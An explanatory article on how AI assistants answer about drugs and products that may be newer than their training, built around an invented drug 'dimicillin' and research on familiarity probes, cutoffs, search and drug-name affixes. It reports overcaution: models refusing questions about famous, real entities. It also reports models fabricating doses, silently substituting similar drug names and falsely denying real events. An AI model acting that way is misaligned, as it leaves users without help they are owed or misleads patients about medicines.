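# How AI assistants should answer about products, drugs and other names that may be newer than their training

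## What an assistant faces when it meets a name it may never have learned

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from text to write answers. That text stops at some date, but people also ask about medicines, phones, software versions and companies that got their names later. An assistant with web search can sometimes look such a name up. Otherwise it has to answer from what it learned in training, and it may invent details, deny that a real thing exists, or hedge so widely that it stops being useful on things it does know.

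Suppose a user asks for the usual adult dose of dimicillin, a drug that doesn't exist. Researchers made up the name for *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models read drug names. They joined a meaningless stem to -cillin, the real ending that marks penicillin antibiotics, and used a Google search to check that no actual drug has that name.

### How a name gets into a model

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rare word like dimicillin would be split into several fragments, perhaps including the familiar ending "-cillin". During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that came next a little more probable. Nobody enters facts one by one. If enough sentences call ampicillin a penicillin, the adjustments add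 up until the model completes such a sentence correctly. "Knowing" a fact means little more for a model than being able to complete sentences this way.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked individual facts through the training of OLMo-7B, an open research model. Each time the model trained on a fact, the probability it gave to the correct wording jumped, then fell again as it trained on other text. A model retains a fact when the fact recurs often enough for these gains to exceed the losses in between.

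To measure how often a model must see a fact to learn it, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) planted invented facts in the training text of small models and tested them with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Those counts probably don't apply to the far larger models behind commercial assistants. But *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that, in models of up to 176 billion weights, accuracy also depended on how many training documents mentioned the things in a question and its answer.

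A developer watching the overall training error could easily miss that a model has learned rare facts poorly. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) compared ordinary training with training in a coarser number format. On synthetic facts that appeared one to four times, the coarser format raised the error by 0.67 to 0.85 nats, a unit of training error. The average increase over the whole training stream, where frequent facts dominate, was 0.04 nats.

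### Where the knowledge stops

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date, as stated by its developer, after which its training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026 for that model. Amazon's cloud service launched the model on September 8, 2026 and, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, will not retire it before September 8, 2027. The cutoff was therefore more than four months old at launch and will be more than sixteen months old on the earliest possible retirement date. A drug first named in May 2026 will be missing from the model's training data that whole time.

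A model's knowledge is also sparser for the period just before its training data ends. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, distinguishes the end of a model's training data from the date through which its knowledge is most reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, those dates are July 2025 and January 2025. The gap probably exists because people keep writing about a new thing for years, and training data that ends a few months after the thing appeared includes only the earliest of that writing.

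*KoAGE* (2026) tested how well models know new Korean words. On words from expert reports, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71% for those that first appeared in 2020 and 41% for those from 2024, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 59% to 28%. Some of the drop occurs because newer words have fewer mentions. But across five recent models, scores still fell by about 3.5 percentage points for each year newer a word was, even after the researchers allowed for mentions, though their count is only a stand-in for what was in the models' training data. Similar tests can also estimate a model's effective cutoff, the date when its measured knowledge ends, which can differ from its stated cutoff.

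Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes model knowledge as "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche", and for training purposes rare and recent names are similar. Training a finished model on newer documents, an obvious remedy, runs into the same difficulty. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tested this and found that how often an entity appeared was the best predictor of whether a model learned the updated facts about it. Models improved briefly on frequently mentioned entities and then slipped back. They learned almost nothing about rare ones, several of which were never learned by any model.

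### Why an answer comes out anyway

A database with no entry for dimicillin returns nothing, but a language model has no equivalent of the empty result. For any input, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one and repeats the process. After "the usual adult dose of dimicillin is", the probable continuation is a number and the letters "mg", because similar sentences usually continue that way, and the ending -cillin makes doses typical of other penicillins more likely. Inference from the name, which means describing a thing from the form of its name, may well get the drug's class right, but it gives no grounds for stating a dose.

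Learning to predict text also doesn't teach a model to voice doubt in the right places. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) examined models without chat training, including GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose about two and a half times on fabricated history, so the model did respond internally to the unfamiliar material. Yet the models didn't use phrases such as "perhaps" or "not sure" more often when questions went beyond their training data. How often they expressed doubt depended on the habits of the writers they had learned from.

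Developers then train the raw model to act as an assistant, and at this stage they can teach it to say that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual ways of scoring models discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model tuned to do well on such tests will guess. The paper proposes changing the main benchmarks so that a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know".

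### Four cases behind one question

If the user had asked about ampicillin, the decision would be simple. The drug is well known and a great many documents give its dose, so the assistant should answer.

Suppose instead that dimicillin were an old but rare drug, sold by one company in two countries in the 1970s and mentioned in a dozen scanned papers. The name may have appeared in the model's training data, and the model may even have learned that dimicillin is an antibiotic without ever learning the dose. A good reply would share the little that is known and refer the user to a reference work for the dose.

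Or imagine that a regulator approved dimicillin three months after the cutoff. It is then a post-cutoff name, meaning that it refers to a real thing that appeared after the model's knowledge ended. The user may be holding the box. The assistant can help by saying that it doesn't recognise the drug, that the drug may be newer than its training data, and that the leaflet or a pharmacist will have the dose.

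Dimicillin is an invented name that refers to no real drug. Either somebody made it up for a test, or a user misread a prescription for a real penicillin and typed what they thought they saw. The assistant should ask about the spelling first and not offer a dose, because a user who misread the prescription has a different drug.

An assistant asked about dimicillin may be unable to tell from the name alone whether regulators approved the drug after the assistant's training cutoff or the drug never existed. The text written before the cutoff can be exactly the same in both cases, and identical training on identical text produces an identical model, however capable. The assistant therefore needs other evidence, such as the rest of the user's message or a search. In practice it usually has a little more to go on, since a drug often carries its generic name through years of trials before approval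 and a few early reports may have reached the training data. A new phone or software release may have no such early reports.

### What the cases look like from inside

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers can record these activations and train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from them. To build a probe for names, they run the model on many names it should have learned and many it shouldn't have, record the activations, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The probe measures familiarity, which is how strongly the model's internal state marks a name as one that appeared in training. A name can be familiar even if the model hasn't learned facts about it, much as a person can recognise a face without knowing whose it is.

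In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used a related tool, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, most of which are off at any given time. They sorted real basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could state facts about them, and looked for features that differed between the two groups. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one feature switched on for the entities the model could not describe. It also switched on for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and for an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

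The same researchers then tried 283 song titles released after the models' cutoff. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" feature fired on 53% of them and the matching "known" feature on 6%. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13.4%. So rare, misspelled, invented and post-cutoff names can all set off the same internal signal. But nearly half the new songs failed to trigger it in Gemma, and the researchers concede that some of the titles may overlap with text from before the cutoff.

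In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) gave four Polish models the names of famous athletes, obscure real athletes and invented ones. He measured how widely activity spread across the models' internal units just before the answer began, and scored how well that measure separated the groups, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1.0 meaning perfect separation. It scored 0.97 to 1.00 at separating famous names from obscure ones, but only 0.70 to 0.82 at separating obscure names from invented ones. A probe trained specifically on obscure and invented names did better, at 0.82 to 0.91, so the models' internal activity does differ somewhat between the two. Brzezinka suspects that much of this difference comes from the spelling and plausibility of the invented names. He concludes that the signal reflects how familiar a name is, not whether the person exists.

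Familiarity is also a matter of degree. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found that in models adapted to Polish, the probe's score rose with an entity's readership on Polish Wikipedia, while in two more general model families it barely changed. An old drug with a few dozen mentions may therefore fall anywhere between ampicillin and dimicillin in familiarity.

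Models' answers also show this resemblance between non-existent and rare things. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 plausible terms and names that appear nowhere in a corpus of billions of documents, and compared how often models declined to answer about those, about rare real things and about common ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rates for non-existent things had a correlation of 0.777 with the rates for rare things and 0.306 with the rates for common things.

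### Three errors and who pays for them

Fabrication means stating specific facts about something the model knows nothing about. If the assistant answers the dimicillin question with a confident dose in milligrams, it puts at risk the patient who swallows the tablets or the nurse who trusted the figure. Jung and Gonen point out that rare terms are common in medicine and law, where users often lack the expertise to catch a mistake.

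The wording of a wrong answer often gives the user little warning. A hedge is wording that tells the user the model does not know the thing or is unsure of its answer. The strongest hedge is abstention, which means declining to give the requested fact. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of errors and overconfidence across models, found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers. Brzezinka's Polish models hedged even less, giving two refusals and one hedge in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of which were about people who do not exist. However, his prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged caution.

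False denial is the opposite mistake, in which the model tells the user that something real does not exist because it was missing from the model's training. Someone with a genuine prescription for a new drug may then doubt the pharmacist or not take the medicine. A wrong correction, in which the model substitutes a similar name, may be worse, because the user would get a correct dose for the wrong medicine. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, and the model answered Berlin, though it had no information about him. They then artificially strengthened the model's "unknown" feature. At one setting, the model replied that it could find no information about such a player. At higher settings, it responded as if the user meant "Leo Barnhart, a professional soccer player". Jung and Gonen also describe models that swap in a similar-looking term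 without mentioning it.

Over-hedging, or hedging about things the model does know, does harm that is harder to notice. Someone who asks about ampicillin and gets a disclaimer instead of an answer hasn't been helped, and after enough needless warnings may skip one that matters. Brzezinka also put his athlete questions to Gemma-4-12B, a model that does decline to answer. It refused every time on 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones, but also on 7 of the 42 famous ones. Jung and Gonen found a similar pattern across models. Those that most reliably declined to describe non-existent things, such as Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to decline more often on common, real ones.

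## Three views of what the assistant should rely on

A developer who wants to prevent fabrication, false denial and over-hedging has to decide what the assistant should rely on when asked about a name like dimicillin. Researchers and companies have proposed three things: the model's internal familiarity signal, the time since its training ended, and a search engine. Few people would rely on only one of these, and they disagree mainly about which to trust first.

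### Acting on familiarity

Researchers who favour this approach argue that developers don't need to give the model a new ability, because it already has a familiarity signal that they can connect to its answer.

Ferrando and colleagues rest much of their case on having found their "known" and "unknown" features in the raw, text-predicting version of Gemma 2, which Google had not yet trained to act as an assistant. Yet when they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the assistant version, that version declined nearly every question about entities it didn't know. They conclude that assistant training probably repurposed a mechanism the raw model already had. They also cite Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which mentions that training examples encouraging refusals made the model more factual. If the raw model already separates known from unknown names, such examples only have to teach it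 how to respond to each.

Brzezinka refines this argument by distinguishing two things a refusal depends on: how familiar the name is, and a policy, meaning a learned habit of abstaining when familiarity is low. In his 2026 study of graded familiarity, probes could tell real names from invented ones in all four model families, but models from three of the families never declined to answer. The exception, Gemma-4-12B, declined about half the time or more on real people but only 3% of the time on cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies that operates in addition to the familiarity signal. On his account, the other three families have the signal but lack a policy for using it.

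Developers could supply the missing policy through training. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) describes a method that first works out which shifts in a model's activations would encourage it to answer when it can and abstain when it can't. A small part of the model then learns to produce those shifts itself, so the activations don't have to be adjusted during use. Brzezinka suggests leaving the model unchanged and adding software that would read a familiarity probe before the model answers and send questions about unfamiliar names to a search tool. The probe needs only one pass through the model and acts in time to prevent a fabricated answer, whereas many other detectors need a finished answer to examine.

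Relying on familiarity is also practical because it requires no internet connection or knowledge of today's date, and it works for old, rare drugs as well as new ones.

Ferrando and colleagues note that a model may register whether it can recall facts about an entity and still lack other kinds of self-knowledge. Brzezinka hasn't tested real post-cutoff names, and he is unsure how much his probes respond to spelling, which matters a good deal for drugs. New penicillins have the same ending as old ones, so a signal that depended on odd spelling would work worst on the most ordinary-looking names. Low familiarity also wouldn't show whether a drug is new, obscure or misspelled.

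### Reasoning from dates

Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it and got the answer "That didn't happen." Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) recounts the exchange and reports that the version *Wired* used had a training cutoff of September 2024. Having no memory of an event after the cutoff is no evidence that it didn't happen, just as a person who had seen no news for over a year would have had no grounds to deny the capture.

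Anthropic has written this reasoning into Claude's system prompt, the instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of a page where Anthropic publishes these instructions, gives the end of June 2026 as the cutoff for the model's reliable knowledge and leaves a slot for the current date. Claude should answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would if talking to someone today. If a user makes a claim about later events that Claude can't check without search, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" it.

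This method requires the model to know only its training cutoff and today's date, both of which the developer can put in the prompt. If a user writes in December 2026 about a drug that a regulator approved "this autumn", and the cutoff was before then, the model can conclude that it can't have learned of the approval in training. It doesn't have to examine its own activations or tell a real drug from an invented one. The assistant can also give the user this reason for its ignorance, and a user who has the drug's box in hand can judge whether the reason fits.

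Dates also help to separate facts that may have changed from things that may have newly appeared. If asked who holds a public office, Claude should give the latest name it has and add that this may be out of date. For a drug first named after the cutoff, Claude has no earlier facts to fall back on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) similarly advises that when facts such as prices or product releases may have changed, a model without search should answer in general terms and say that the details may have changed. OpenAI adds that the model should never make up exact figures when it is uncertain.

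Anthropic doesn't rely on dates alone. In its prompt, it tells Claude to mention the cutoff only when it is relevant, presumably because a notice on every answer would be over-hedging. It separately tells Claude to say it doesn't know, rather than guess, whenever it has no real basis for a figure or a name, even if the gap has nothing to do with dates. The prompt also repeatedly directs users to web search, but it applies only to Anthropic's website and phone apps. A company that builds a product on the same model writes its own instructions and may leave the dates out.

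The larger difficulty is that most names come without a date. If a user asks for the usual adult dose of dimicillin, nothing in the question suggests that the drug is recent. Often the only sign that it might be is that the name is unfamiliar to the model. So for names without dates, the dates approach depends first on familiarity, and dates mainly affect how likely each explanation for an unfamiliar name is. If a user types an unfamiliar drug name a week after the cutoff, the name is probably rare or misspelled. Sixteen months after the cutoff, the chance that the drug is new is much higher.

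### Looking the name up

One view is that an assistant should rely on evidence from outside the model, because models are poor judges of what they know. Jung and Gonen regard models' inability to identify the limits of their own knowledge as an inherent flaw. They noticed, though, that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often decline to describe non-existent things when they search first, probably because the search finds no match, a result that a language model can't return on its own.

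OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.2 states this view forcefully in a sample prompt for a research agent. The prompt requires the agent to browse for product specifications, for software libraries that could have changed, and for any question containing a term it is unsure about or suspects is a typo. The agent would have to look up dimicillin for both of those last two reasons. It must also browse when it can't decide whether browsing would help. The argument for such a strict rule is that a needless search takes a few seconds and a little money, while skipping a necessary one may lead to a wrong dose.

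Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, argue that small models should always search. They found that small models searched less often than large ones despite knowing less. They then let two small models answer from memory on just the 5% of queries where a probe rated them most confident, and the models' scores still fell by about 5 and 9 points. This counts against letting a model decide by its own confidence whether to search, because its confidence should have been most reliable on those queries. As a remedy, the researchers trained small models on worked examples in which the model looked up every fact, and removed examples that contained phrases such as "I remember".

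Others would have the assistant store fewer facts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that he would like models to have "less memory so that they have to look things up". Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, built small models of this kind. Before training, they replaced most names of people, places and organisations with labels such as PERSON184, so the models learned language but very little about particular people, places or organisations. Such a model has learned little more about a famous company than about one founded last week, and it has to use the documents it is given for facts about either. With retrieved documents, these models answered more accurately than ordinary models of the same size and abstained more often. However, they had at most about three billion weights and were trained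 further for each test, so they are far from being general assistants.

Those who favour searching make large concessions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy assumes accurate search results. They also found that a larger model, with 32 billion weights, could answer its most confident tenth of queries from memory with almost no loss, so the case for always searching weakens as models grow. Karpathy doesn't want a model to look up everything, because it needs some knowledge to think with. He imagines a model that "knows that it doesn't know", but the argument for searching is that models are bad at this. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also ties needless searching to a model's ability to recognise its own limits, and warns that noisy or irrelevant results can make a model worse at abstaining.

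OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* is more moderate. It recommends decision rules instead of absolute commands about when to search, and suggests starting an ordinary question with one broad search. It also warns that a lack of evidence shouldn't automatically become a factual "no". This matters for a new drug, because an empty result may mean only that the search engine hasn't indexed the first pages about it. The GPT-5.2 sample prompt also forbids the agent from asking clarifying questions unless the user requests them, which would stop it from checking the spelling with someone who misread a prescription.

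### Where the views part

An assistant could use all three kinds of evidence. Low familiarity with a name could trigger a search, and the dates could shape the reply if the search found nothing. How much it should rely on each depends on five factual questions.

The choice between these views depends partly on how far names mislead. If the form of a name usually indicates the right class of thing, and the model claims no more than that, an assistant without search can still give a useful partial answer, and there is less reason to look everything up. But if a well-known ending makes a new name seem familiar to the model, familiarity becomes unreliable where users most need it, which favours search. Numbered products may favour relying on dates, because a phone numbered one higher than the latest the model knows is probably newer than its training cutoff, whereas the ending -cillin doesn't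 indicate a drug's age.

The choice also depends on whether models have a familiarity signal for real post-cutoff names and, if so, whether it governs their answers. If both are true, developers can strengthen a mechanism that already works. If the signal exists but has little influence, they would have to train the model to use it or read it with an outside probe. If the signal is missing for new names, they are left with dates and search. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found that the "unknown" feature described by Ferrando and colleagues produces abstention when researchers push it far beyond its normal range, but accounts for only a small part of abstention within that range. Their result is evidence against the idea that models already rely on this feature. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a model could learn to use familiarity, which other parts of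 its activations may carry.

Reasoning from dates depends on whether a model can accurately identify its own training cutoff. If it can, it could apply the rule in any product, even when the prompt doesn't supply the date. If it can't, the developer has to supply the date, and even a correct date may mislead. When the effective cutoff is earlier than the stated one, the model treats a drug named in the months between them as one it should recognise, and may then deny that the drug exists. Such errors would be a reason to prefer search, or a familiarity signal that doesn't use dates.

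Relying on familiarity requires training that makes a model hedge on an unfamiliar drug name like dimicillin without changing its answers about a familiar one like ampicillin. CASAL's developers aim for this, but *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that training models to abstain can leave them too cautious or still prone to fabricate. If hedging spreads to well-known drugs, search becomes the better default, because the assistant can still answer after an unnecessary search, while an unnecessary refusal leaves the user without an answer. A date rule might also work better than trained caution in that case, since developers can limit it to matters that could be recent.

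Finally, if assistants searched whenever they should and found reliable pages, familiarity and dates would matter mainly where search was unavailable. Assistants don't always do this. ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture even though the product could search, and two days later it searched and answered correctly. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) found that even the commercial models that chose best when to search relied partly on cues in the question, such as a year or the word "recent", while another model often abstained without using its search tool. A bare drug name contains no such cue. If lapses like these are common, the assistant needs some other prompt to search, and familiarity is the obvious candidate when a question is little more than an unknown name.

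## How much a name gives away: drug suffixes and model numbers

The ending of dimicillin is informative because the World Health Organization (WHO) controls which real drugs get it. The WHO selects an international nonproprietary name for each new medicinal substance, the generic name that any manufacturer may use. Drugs of one class usually share part of that name. Penicillins end in -cillin, and beta blockers, a group of heart drugs, end in -olol. Captopril and ramipril share the ending -pril and lower blood pressure by blocking the same enzyme. The shared part can also come first, as cef- does in the names of cephalosporin antibiotics.

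The system helps both pharmacists and language models identify the class of a drug they have never seen before. A model whose training ended before a new penicillin got its name can still recognise it as a penicillin from its ending. It can't do this for the first drug of a new class if the WHO coined the class's ending after the model's training data ended.

Ampicillin shares the ending -cillin with related drugs, and the WHO calls this shared part the stem. Kaijie Mo and colleagues, who made up the name dimicillin for *What's in a Name?*, instead call -cillin the affix and ampi- the stem. The rest of this section follows their usage.

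### Real endings on invented names

Mo and colleagues used the American Medical Association's list of 655 affixes, which gives a definition and an example drug for each. They dropped two irregular names and built a set of three names around each of the rest. For example, one set contains the real drug ampicillin, the made-up name dimicillin, which keeps the affix "-cillin", and the made-up name dimiglimto, which has no meaningful part. If a model treats dimicillin as a drug more readily than dimiglimto, the affix is probably the reason, because both names begin with "dimi-".

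Ten models answered two kinds of question about these names. In the multiple-choice task, they had to say what dimicillin is, with four options: the definition that fits the affix, two definitions of unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open-ended task, they had to say whether the drug was effective and appropriate for a condition the real drug treats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each reply treated the name as a real medication. Its verdicts matched human labels on 92.3% of 300 replies.

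Real affixes made the models more likely to choose the matching definition and to discuss the invented name as a medicine. In the multiple-choice task, the effect was stronger in larger models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Google's Gemini Flash models, than in models with 7 billion weights. This may be because larger models have learned the naming system better.

The open-ended task produced a different ranking. Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, two small models with extra medical training, often accepted ampicillin, dimicillin and dimiglimto alike. Meditron3 is a medically trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, which distinguished more between real and meaningless names, so the medical training probably caused this. A model trained on thousands of questions about real drugs may have learned that the name in a medical question is always a drug.

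Drug affixes misled models even in implausible names. Models still tended to describe a medication when asked about "tablecillin", which adds -cillin to an everyday word. They also did so when asked only what an invented drug was, with no disease mentioned. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before it answers, was the most cautious model in these extra tests.

Some answers that these tests treat as mistakes would be right for a real drug. If dimicillin had been approved after the model's cutoff, the penicillin definition would be the correct choice and "non-existent drug" would be a false denial. None of the four options let a model say that it didn't recognise the name but that the ending suggested a penicillin. In the open-ended task, that reply could count as accepting the drug, because the judge was told to count any discussion of the name in a medical context. The results therefore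 show how strongly an affix influences a model's answers and can't be read as rates of fabrication.

More worrying, the models seldom expressed uncertainty. When they accepted an invented drug with a real affix, Gemini 3 Flash expressed uncertainty in 1.8% of replies, OLMo-3-7B in 27.1% and Meditron3 in 33.6%. All three hedged slightly more often about real drugs, at 5.0%, 28.3% and 41.9%, so a user couldn't have told real drugs from invented ones by the tone of the answer.

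Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made them accept fewer invented drugs but also reject somewhat more real ones. The reasoning seems to have made them more likely to reject names in general, without making them much better at telling real names from invented ones.

Models also respond to some affixes more consistently than others. Mo and colleagues attached each affix to ten meaningless stems and tested two of the smaller models on the resulting names. Responses were among the most consistent for the affixes of targeted cancer drugs, such as those that block PARP, an enzyme that repairs DNA. These affixes specify what the drug acts on, which leaves less room for error. It is unclear how many affixes produce such consistent responses, because the researchers write in their main text that few do and in an appendix that many do.

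### Separating the ending from the drug

A model that correctly calls ampicillin a penicillin may know the drug or may have read the affix. To separate the two, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each name and recorded the probability that the model gave to the right definition, or to "Yes" in the open-ended task:

- RR is the real name, with its real stem and real affix (ampicillin).
- NR has a nonce stem, meaning a meaningless one, and the real affix (dimicillin).
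- RN has the real stem and a nonce affix.
- NN is nonce throughout (dimiglimto).

The difference RR − NN is how much more the model makes of the real name than of a meaningless string. Three scores divide up that difference:

- Affix score = (NR − NN) / (RR − NN)
- Stem score = (RN − NN) / (RR − NN)
- Whole-name score = (RR − NR − RN + NN) / (RR − NN)

Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 when only the affix is real, 0.2 when only the stem is real, and 0.1 when neither is. The probability is 0.8 higher with both parts real than with neither. The affix alone adds 0.6, so the affix score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The stem alone adds 0.1, so the stem score is 0.125. The whole-name score is (0.9 − 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.1) / 0.8, also 0.125. It measures the increase that appears only when the real stem and the real affix occur together, so it is the best sign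 that the model has learned something about this particular drug.

The three scores always add up to 1, but a single score can be below 0 or above 1. In the example, if the model's confidence had been higher for the invented name (0.95) than for the real one (0.9), the affix score would have been about 1.06.

The researchers averaged each score over ten sets of nonce parts and sorted the 653 drugs by whichever score was largest. They labelled a drug "mixed" if no score led by at least 0.1, and "no signal" if the model didn't reliably favour the real name over nonsense by more than 0.1. The calculation needs a model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide, so the researchers applied it to three open models of about 7 billion weights.

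| Model and task | Whole name | Affix | Stem | Mixed | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, multiple choice | 115 | 120 | 11 | 23 | 384 |
| OLMo-3-7B, open-ended | 172 | 80 | 34 | 33 | 334 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 157 | 206 | 9 | 31 | 250 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended | 187 | 110 | 60 | 38 | 258 |
| Meditron3-7B, multiple choice | 152 | 204 | 9 | 46 | 242 |
| Meditron3-7B, open-ended | 97 | 39 | 23 | 20 | 474 |

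In the multiple-choice task, all three models relied on the affix for more drugs than they identified by the whole name. The opposite was true when the task was to judge whether a drug suits a condition. An affix is often enough to choose a drug's class from a list, but answering a question about treatment takes more knowledge of the drug itself.

The largest group in every row is "no signal". *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), an account of the study by Ai2, the institute that makes OLMo, reports that OLMo showed little specific knowledge of 51–59% of the drugs. It chose the right definition of these drugs from four options about as often as random guessing would. The 51–59% figure doesn't apply to the drugs people usually ask about, because the medical association's list gives one example for each affix, however obscure, and 37 of the 653 names never occur in OLMo's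 training text. A model that accepts everything, as Meditron3 did in the open-ended task, can also produce "no signal" results.

Identifying a drug's class correctly is poor evidence that a model knows the drug. OLMo gave the right definition the highest probability in 88.2% of multiple-choice trials for drugs in the whole-name group and 86.6% for drugs in the affix group. A test of drug classes alone would therefore show almost no difference between the two groups.

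You can't tell from the models' explanations either. Mo and colleagues took 70 real drugs from the affix group, along with invented versions that kept only the affix, and asked the three models to explain their choices. When Meditron3 chose the matching definition, it mentioned the affix in 1 of 65 explanations for real drugs and 2 of 42 for invented ones. OLMo did so in 12 of 26 explanations for invented drugs but only 3 of 56 for real ones.

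Ai2 reports that OLMo seemed to depend more on the affix when a drug was rarer in training, but the data support this only weakly. In the multiple-choice task, the correlation between a drug's frequency in the training text and its affix score was −0.21, and in the open-ended task there was no significant correlation. More frequent drugs tended to have higher whole-name scores in both tasks, but those correlations were below 0.2.

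### Where the model reads the affix

To find where in the model an affix has its effect, Mo and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. They recorded OLMo's activations while it processed a question about a name like dimicillin. Then they ran the same question with a fully meaningless name, replacing one activation at a time with the recorded one. If this raised the probability of the penicillin definition, the recorded activation carried information from the affix.

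The strongest effects were at the last token of the drug's name in roughly layers 2 to 10 of the model's 32. In later layers, they were at the last token of the whole question, where the model produces its answer. The model apparently associates the name with a class early on and passes that information forward. Restoring the real stem instead of the affix had much less effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

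Patching also confirmed that the scores reflect a real difference between the two groups. For drugs in the affix group, activations from an invented name with the right ending worked nearly as well as those from the real name. For drugs in the whole-name group, the real name added more. The researchers also examined checkpoints saved during OLMo's training and found that it learned what affixes mean before it learned to recognise individual drugs.

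They also found a single direction in OLMo's layer 8 activations that controlled how much the model relied on the affix. Pushing the activations one way made the model switch to "non-existent drug" in 84% of the cases where it had strongly preferred the matching definition. Pushing them the other way produced the reverse switch in 76% of cases. This isn't yet a remedy for fabrication, because making a model rely less on affixes could lead it to deny more often that real new drugs exist, since the model in this test switched to denial.

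### From the right class to the wrong dose

Affixes carry real information about a drug's class, so Ai2 doesn't regard relying on them as a problem in itself. It becomes a problem when the model uses the class in place of facts about the drug. Mo and colleagues examined 70 replies in which various models had treated an invented drug as real, and checked each claim against information about real drugs. In 22 replies, every claim could be traced to a real drug. Another 33 mixed such claims with made-up ones. In total, 55 of the 70 replies contained facts about a real drug, often because the model had mistaken the invented name for another name for that drug.

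These facts are dangerous because they are true of other drugs. A user who searches for a claim may find it in a reputable reference work, listed under a drug whose name has a similar ending.

The same thing happens with real drugs. Seliciclib is an experimental cancer drug, and its ending marks a group of drugs that block enzymes involved in cell division. OLMo correctly identified the group, but then described seliciclib as a breast cancer treatment that had succeeded in large trials, using targets, trials and results from other drugs in the group. The affix score for seliciclib was 1.43.

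Antazoline had an even higher affix score, 2.27, but OLMo got its mechanism wrong. Antazoline is an antihistamine, which relieves allergies. Naphazoline has the same ending, but it works by narrowing blood vessels. When asked whether antazoline helps with allergic conjunctivitis, an eye inflammation, OLMo described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels and doesn't treat the allergy. Some endings cover drugs that work in different ways, so even an inference about class should be no more specific than the ending allows. By contrast, OLMo correctly described minocycline and zolpidem, which both had high whole-name scores.

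Doses can differ widely within a class. Patients commonly take 50 to 150 milligrams of captopril a day, but only 2.5 to 10 of ramipril. An assistant that inferred one dose from the other could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The WHO didn't design its naming system to convey strength, which depends on how the body absorbs and breaks down each substance.

Instructions for taking a drug vary within a class too. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, a study of chatbot answers about HIV drugs, reports that ChatGPT said patients could take ainovirine with or without food, although the official instruction is to take it on an empty stomach. Patients should take rilpivirine, an HIV drug with the same ending, with a meal. In the same study, the chatbot Doubao advised leaving two hours between rilpivirine and antacids, but the guidelines require four. The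 study didn't test whether the names caused these errors, but no one could work out the correct answers from the ending -virine.

Models also make errors about doses and interactions when they check ordinary prescriptions. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a system checked 213 prescriptions without reference material and made 42 errors that reviewers classed as hallucinations. Of these, 19 were wrong advice about doses, 16 were interactions that the package insert didn't mention, and 7 were about what a drug is for.

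A drug class inferred from a name can still be useful for safety. Someone with a penicillin allergy has good reason to ask a pharmacist about any unfamiliar drug ending in -cillin, and if the inference is wrong, they have only asked an unnecessary question. Inferring that a drug is safe because nothing in its name suggests a problem would be much riskier.

### Brand names and Pokémon

Companies choose their own brand names, which usually lack the WHO's class endings. For example, bictegravir has an ending that marks a class of HIV drugs, but its manufacturer sells it in a combination tablet named Biktarvy. A user reading the box is likely to type the name in the largest letters, which is often the brand.

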